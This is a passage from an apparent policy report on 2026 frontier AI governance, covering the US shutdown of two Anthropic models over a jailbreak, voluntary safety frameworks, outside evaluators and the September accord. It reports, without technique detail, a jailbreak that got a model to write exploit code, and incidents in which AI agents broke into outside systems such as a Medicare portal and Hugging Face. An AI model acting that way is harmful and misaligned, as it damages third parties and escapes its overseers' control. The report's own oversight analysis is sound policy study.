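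Delaying a new model in one country protects only that country. The delay could keep criminals there from using the model for a month and give hospitals time to prepare, but it couldn't prevent a pandemic that began abroad or an accident inside an American laboratory. That is a good argument for Burnham's attempt to get many governments to agree on the same rules.

Governments have shown that they can influence foreign AI companies when the harm is public. In January 2026, users of the social network X used its Grok chatbot to produce sexualised images of real people. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its response, Britain's online safety regulator opened a formal investigation, and Japan's government asked X to make changes. X restricted the feature that month. But these governments were responding to images that anyone could see. Without a right to inspect unreleased models,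 they would have had much less evidence of a danger inside one.

International agreement also depends on the countries where the developers are based. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI standards at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could weaken or prevent the Manchester Compact. Britain has been cautious about joining other efforts, and by 22 September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

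The United States can also control how much access other governments get to advanced models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, said at the July hearing that Washington had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan defended the voluntary arrangement but described Britain's ability to examine these models as "very tenuous".

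## What happened when the United States used its existing powers on a frontier model?

The American government has more direct control over frontier developers than any of these four, because most leading developers are American. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic take two models offline for almost three weeks. Supporters of the light-touch approach can cite this as proof that a government can stop a model without an AI regulator. Critics can reply that the government had to improvise a licensing system in a day, and did it badly.

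### The voluntary tools

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* reports that CAISI can test these three companies' models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testing those versions helps show what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. But CAISI can't delay a release, whatever it finds.

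Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, added a way to identify the most dangerous models. The order requires officials to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability (Federal Register). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can't refuse this label, although they can refuse to give the government early access. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA uses "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

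An earlier outline of the order suggested 90 days of government access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). After industry complained of overregulation, the White House postponed the signing and cut the period to 30 days.

The order's disclaimer about licensing doesn't stop a department from using a licensing power it already has under another law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used such a power.

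### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

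On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials phoned at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

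The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not describe the jailbreak or say what Anthropic would have to fix.

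Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut out everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that night that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, require a licence when an item might reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

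Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this use of the law was new because the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if the foreigners received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked this power.

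In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI Model* reports that senior officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House had discussed the letter over about 24 hours. The State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve it, although they do have to approve licence applications. Kessler's answer is harder to reconcile with the 2018 Act, which requires officials to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public comment.

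### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA decided the company's first changes weren't good enough and asked for more. CAISI had no more legal power than before, but Anthropic couldn't restore its models until Lutnick was satisfied, so CAISI's technical opinion now had the effect of a licensing decision.

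On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained under the original order and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

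The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but blocks more harmless coding requests than before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

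### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline, and two White House offices asked it to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

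OpenAI agreed, and released the model on 26 June to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers and cyber defenders. teiss reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to thorough safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

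OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official was legally correct, since OpenAI had received only a request, though the company had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused one.

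### Did existing powers solve the problem?

The government acted faster than many licensing bodies would have. It took a leading model offline about a day after Amazon's call, and public access returned 19 days later with a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's restricted launch lasted 13 days, less than half the 30-day period in Trump's order.

But the government acted only after Fable 5 had been public for three days, even though it had helped test the model's safeguards before release. The delay was tolerable because Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it off. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model after three days, and export rules generally don't cover technology that a company has already published.

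The government's action may also have removed little danger. Anthropic gave Amazon's test to other models, and many weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Other security experts made a similar point about rival models in an open letter to the administration.

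The government may have known more than it revealed. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself rather than acting on a phone call, but the government has not published that assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes the case for an emergency shutdown harder to understand.

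These controls also did not cover the worst incidents of that summer, because they were meant to keep foreign users from misusing a released model. On 19 June, while the government was negotiating with Anthropic and reviewing GPT-5.6, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 took part, began two days after the model's public release. Officials had been examining what customers might do with GPT-5.6, but the actions of OpenAI's own agents inside the company were a more urgent problem.

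The episode therefore shows that the US government can stop a model when the developer controls the servers. It is much weaker evidence that the government can recognise which models are dangerous, or that it will do so before they are released.

### Was this worse than having a regulator?

There was no published standard, as critics rightly say. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration, but developers could not know in advance where that level was. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

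A developer was also unlikely to get a prompt independent appeal. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the general law that lets courts review federal agencies, so a challenger has to sue on narrower grounds, such as that the department exceeded its powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on that ground, but the department withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, by which time Anthropic had given the government much of what it wanted.

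The administration did not publish its reasons, so people could suspect almost any motive. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and David Sacks had repeatedly accused the company of exaggerating AI's dangers to win favourable rules. Nolan reports that the administration denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and that White House officials called the controls a last resort. The limits on GPT-5.6 support the administration's account, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. But the administration made a request of OpenAI and gave it time to prepare, whereas the order to Anthropic took effect immediately. One source told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the jailbreak seriously and pausing access.

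The uncertainty was bad for business and could also be bad for safety. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product made by a company Amazon had invested in. The next company to find a jailbreak in a partner's model might tell only the partner. A competitor might exaggerate a minor flaw, knowing that a few phone calls could take a rival's model off the market. A regulator would face the same temptations and could make the same technical mistake. But if it had to publish a standard and give reasons, outsiders could find the mistake and challenge it.

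An export licence is also a poor substitute for a safety order because it controls who may use a model, not whether the model is safe. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied while leaving Fable 5 available to every American, including criminals. A developer that wanted to avoid another complete shutdown could build nationality checks before its next launch. The government would then find it harder to use the same kind of letter to stop a model.

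The record supports the critics on almost every point of procedure, but it doesn't show that the government would have done better by leaving Fable 5 alone. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic itself supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a fair process based on technical facts. Several bills in Congress would create such a power.

### The unpublished framework

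Trump's order gave officials until the beginning of August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it did not publish the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials showed the framework to a group of companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that these companies agreed to it.

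People who attended described the framework to reporters. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

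Open-weight models are exempt for now, although Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering including them. The administration also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This saves testers from studying a model that will soon change, but it means a developer may have been using the model internally for months before anyone in government sees it.

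Attendees could not photograph the document, so a month later even the companies that had agreed to it were relying largely on memory. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The final text also had no process for reporting incidents publicly, although officials presented it two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

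Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the deadlines, the list of agencies involved or the rules for choosing early customers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours large companies, since they have seen the rules and most smaller ones haven't. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that day that outsiders did not know whether the framework restricted sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit Britain's access to new American models.

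In practice, a developer with a very capable model now shows it to the government, lets CAISI test it and gives it to selected partners before releasing it to the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing after its own assessment, and limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

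A less cautious developer could legally skip all these steps. A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next frontier company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

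## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Frontier developers mostly choose their own precautions against catastrophe and publicly promise to take them. They have kept many of the promises that are easy to keep or easy for outsiders to check, such as publishing test results. They have been less reliable about promises that are harder to keep, especially the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

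### Why a company might keep a promise nobody can enforce

A company that breaks a public promise can lose customers, staff and political goodwill. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford adds that politicians may respond with a stricter law, which gives the company another reason to keep its promise. A promise that many companies keep can also gain legal force through negligence suits, or when legislators copy it into law after companies have shown that it works. Early airlines, for example, developed voluntary safety practices that federal regulators later built on.

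In 2023, the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from 15 AI companies. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Congress still hasn't passed a law that covers them.

Companies can also withdraw their promises before anyone makes them law. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which responded to employee protests in 2018 by promising not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated world. That decision may have been right, but Google faced few consequences for it.

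### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than a promise to "be careful", which is too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes them as commitments that take effect when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. The developer names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, chooses tests for it, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with that capability would need. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer must wait until they are. These commitments began as voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

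Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

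The policy did affect Anthropic's behaviour, and it worked as a precaution should. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter protections of the next safety level and accepted the burden they imposed without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

Under a voluntary safety commitment, the developer chooses the risk threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

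Chinese developers have made similar promises. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments in December 2024 to test models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell what it found or whether it changed anything in response.

### The 2023 White House commitments

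*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether companies keep their promises. The team divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had arranged outside testing. They looked for evidence in what the 15 original companies and Apple, which signed in 2024, had published by the end of that year. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

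The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average is a little misleading for catastrophic risk, because many of the low scorers don't build frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

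The frontier developers also had important gaps. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments, and only those two had a qualifying arrangement for sharing information with the government. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model.

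Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, so a company could score poorly even if it protected its model weights well. It might say little about its security because publishing the details could help a thief. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was high, at 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The study also can't show whether companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

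The design of the voluntary commitments was flawed because the White House created no way to monitor them and many were too vague to assess. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their safety teams without saying what powers the teams would have.

### The Seoul commitments and later grades

Companies went further in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

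Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published frameworks just before the Paris summit deadline. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with frameworks, and eight of the 20 signatories still had none. So 60% of signatories had done the easiest part of the commitment, which was to publish a document.

xAI published only a draft for the Paris summit. It missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version and didn't produce one until August, after it had released Grok 4. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had described the early release as experimental, and said it was keeping its public promises. The commitments didn't set a penalty for lateness or appoint anyone to settle such disputes.

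The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked independent experts to grade eight companies' safety practices for its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The experts graded how good the practices were, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

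### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

A company can change a voluntary commitment it finds inconvenient instead of breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The company promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind had already warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

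These clauses are more honest than an absolute promise that a company doesn't expect to keep. But if each company needs to be only slightly safer than the least careful developer, that developer can lower everyone's standards.

Anthropic narrowed its security requirements on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The protection required for Opus 4 no longer had to stop certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind expanded its list of dangers to include models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

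Anthropic made the biggest change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

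Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old structure with published recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and regular reports on the risks from its models, with provision for outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has already met one of these goals, building an automated system to look for jailbreaks almost three months before its target date. This is useful work, but Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

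According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks the earlier specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Critics feel misled, and one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's staff never described the old policy as depending on what other companies did, and argues that the document itself read as unconditional.

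Anthropic may well be right that it would achieve little by stopping alone. But it could have foreseen in 2023 that it would face competition, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep within limits.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. It lists four more versions by July 2026, with marked-up copies that show most of the changes. Its August risk report describes new thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Updating thresholds is sensible when the science is moving fast, but the company has a financial interest in where it sets them, and nobody else has to approve the change.

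Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. OpenAI had halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns two months earlier. Companies can therefore show restraint without having promised it, even at considerable cost. But the company also decides when the pause ends, and a pause on releases doesn't by itself stop training or internal use. Internal use can also cause harm, as it did when OpenAI agents running inside the company attacked Hugging Face.

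### Why it is hard to be careful alone

A simple example shows the pressure that competition creates. Suppose two developers each decide, before every release, whether to keep an expensive safeguard or cut it. The table gives invented figures for their profits from one release, in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B cuts the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
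| A cuts the safeguard | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A company that cuts its safeguard alone gets to market sooner and takes customers from the other. If both cut, neither gets ahead, and accidents and public anger reduce their profits. A earns more by cutting whether B keeps its safeguard (14 instead of 10) or cuts it (6 instead of 3). B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 6, although both would earn 10 if they kept their safeguards. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause is about the top-right cell of the table, where A keeps its safeguard and B cuts.

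Keeping a safeguard can be worthwhile because the companies will compete again at the next release. Suppose B keeps its safeguard as long as A does, but cuts it permanently after seeing A cut. If A cuts, it gains $4 billion once, then loses $4 billion on every later release because it earns $6 billion instead of $10 billion. If the chance of another release is always p, A can expect p/(1 − p) more releases on average. A should therefore keep its safeguard if p is at least 50%, which means at least one more release on average.

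This restraint fails if one release could decide the race. If cutting the safeguard would earn A $34 billion by giving it a lasting lead, the immediate gain would be $24 billion, and A would keep the safeguard only if it expected at least six more releases. Developers who think AI will soon automate AI research may believe they are in this position. Secrecy also weakens restraint. If B took two releases to notice, A would gain $8 billion before B responded. B's response would also be dangerous, because B would punish A by removing a safeguard of its own.

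Publicity can help even without retaliation. If cutting the safeguard would cost a company more than $4 billion in lost customers and staff, it would do better to keep it, whatever the other company did. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of noticing the cut, the loss would have to exceed $8 billion. Publicity therefore works best for promises that outsiders can easily see being kept or broken, such as publishing a safety report, and poorly for promises about internal testing or the security of model weights. A legal penalty changes the company's incentives in the same way, but doesn't depend on whether customers care.

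Even when restraint works, the companies may settle on too little safety. The table includes only their profits, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### What outside evaluators can check

A company can make its promises more believable by letting outsiders examine its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes about 60 pages to the risk of its models secretly acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misbehaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit any harm.

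METR examined that argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

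This is good evidence that outside review is worth having. Readers of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and METR could correct them because it had seen more than they had. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a critical review to be published. But METR couldn't require Anthropic to improve the monitoring or to hold back a model until it did.

The risk report also contains an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) warns that publishing information is a less useful safeguard when an AI system takes part in its own oversight. Checking whether a model's account of itself is accurate and complete is much harder for a reader than checking a company's calculations. Of the six types of AI governance in the study, Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design.

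Evaluators have since gained much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

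Limits on scope may matter more than redactions, because an evaluator can report honestly on everything it saw and still miss the most important event. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded the earlier behaviour that led to the attack.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff may have similar access, but they don't have similar authority. If a bank examiner finds a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to fix it or restrict its business. METR can publish its concerns and hope that the company, its customers or a legislature will act on them. A company could also end the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would look bad.

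### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

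The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A developer needs to protect its secrets, and helping an evaluator doesn't entitle an employee to share anything they like. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the effect on the remaining staff could be harmful, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR are likely to say less. California's whistleblower law offers limited help because it mainly protects reports to public authorities and to responsible people inside the company, not to a private evaluator.

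OpenAI announced its agreement with METR about five weeks later. An evaluator with its own access relies less on individual employees, so the arrangement could reduce the problem. It would help more if OpenAI published clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after months of incidents, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

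*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) details the four steps the companies agreed to. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. The dates below come from the White House statement reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

| Step | What each company promised | Deadline |
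|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from getting into systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
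| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. However, Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the four steps, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to show them to the government or the public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump predicted that they would be "policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That will be hard if they can't see each other's audits.

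Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that companies were already taking some of the accord's four steps or had previously promised to. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important way, because none of the steps requires a company to stop if it can't control a risk.

Internal controls work only if executives listen to the people running them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee could help by giving worried staff someone above the chief executive to report to, but it would still be part of a company with a strong interest in releasing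 its next model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. It also notes that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so falsely claiming to have hired an auditor could be legally risky, much more so than openly deciding not to hire one.

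The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". But Trump promised that day never to "stifle" the technology. His promise weakens one of the main reasons for keeping a voluntary commitment, the fear that breaking it will bring regulation.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to oversee the work, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its officials can call companies to meetings and publicise deadlines, as they did in December, and companies that need the administration's goodwill may take them seriously. But the accord gives the Force no power to inspect a laboratory, fine a company or stop a model. The Force also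 can't reject a company's standards as too weak, and the December agreement requires each company to have only "minimum internal standards" of its own.

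## Can regulatory sandboxes and technical standards handle catastrophic risk?

Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their voluntary commitments. Regulatory sandboxes and technical standards can add outside oversight, because a regulator supervises a sandbox trial and an auditor can check whether a company follows a standard. Both are useful for ordinary products. But a sandbox is safe only if the trial can contain the harm, and the main AI standards describe how a company should manage risk without limiting how much risk it may take.

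### How a sandbox works

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first regulatory sandbox in June 2016. Firms in Britain need authorisation to offer many financial services, and a start-up may struggle to get it for a product that doesn't fit the existing rules. The sandbox lets the start-up try the product on a small number of customers first.

A firm applies with a test plan that includes safeguards for customers. Under the FCA's current process, staff screen the application in 2 to 3 weeks, and a panel of senior officials takes another 8 to 12 weeks to decide. An accepted firm gets a case officer and, if necessary, a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test. The firm reports to the FCA during the test, which usually lasts about six months. Afterwards the firm submits its results and can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

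Firms in this sandbox still have to follow the FCA's rules, though some newer schemes offer to waive a particular rule during the trial. Either way, a sandbox only attracts firms that face a rule they find hard to meet. Under a light-touch approach, a frontier AI developer can already release a model without anyone's approval, so it has little reason to apply for a supervised trial.

### What the evidence measures

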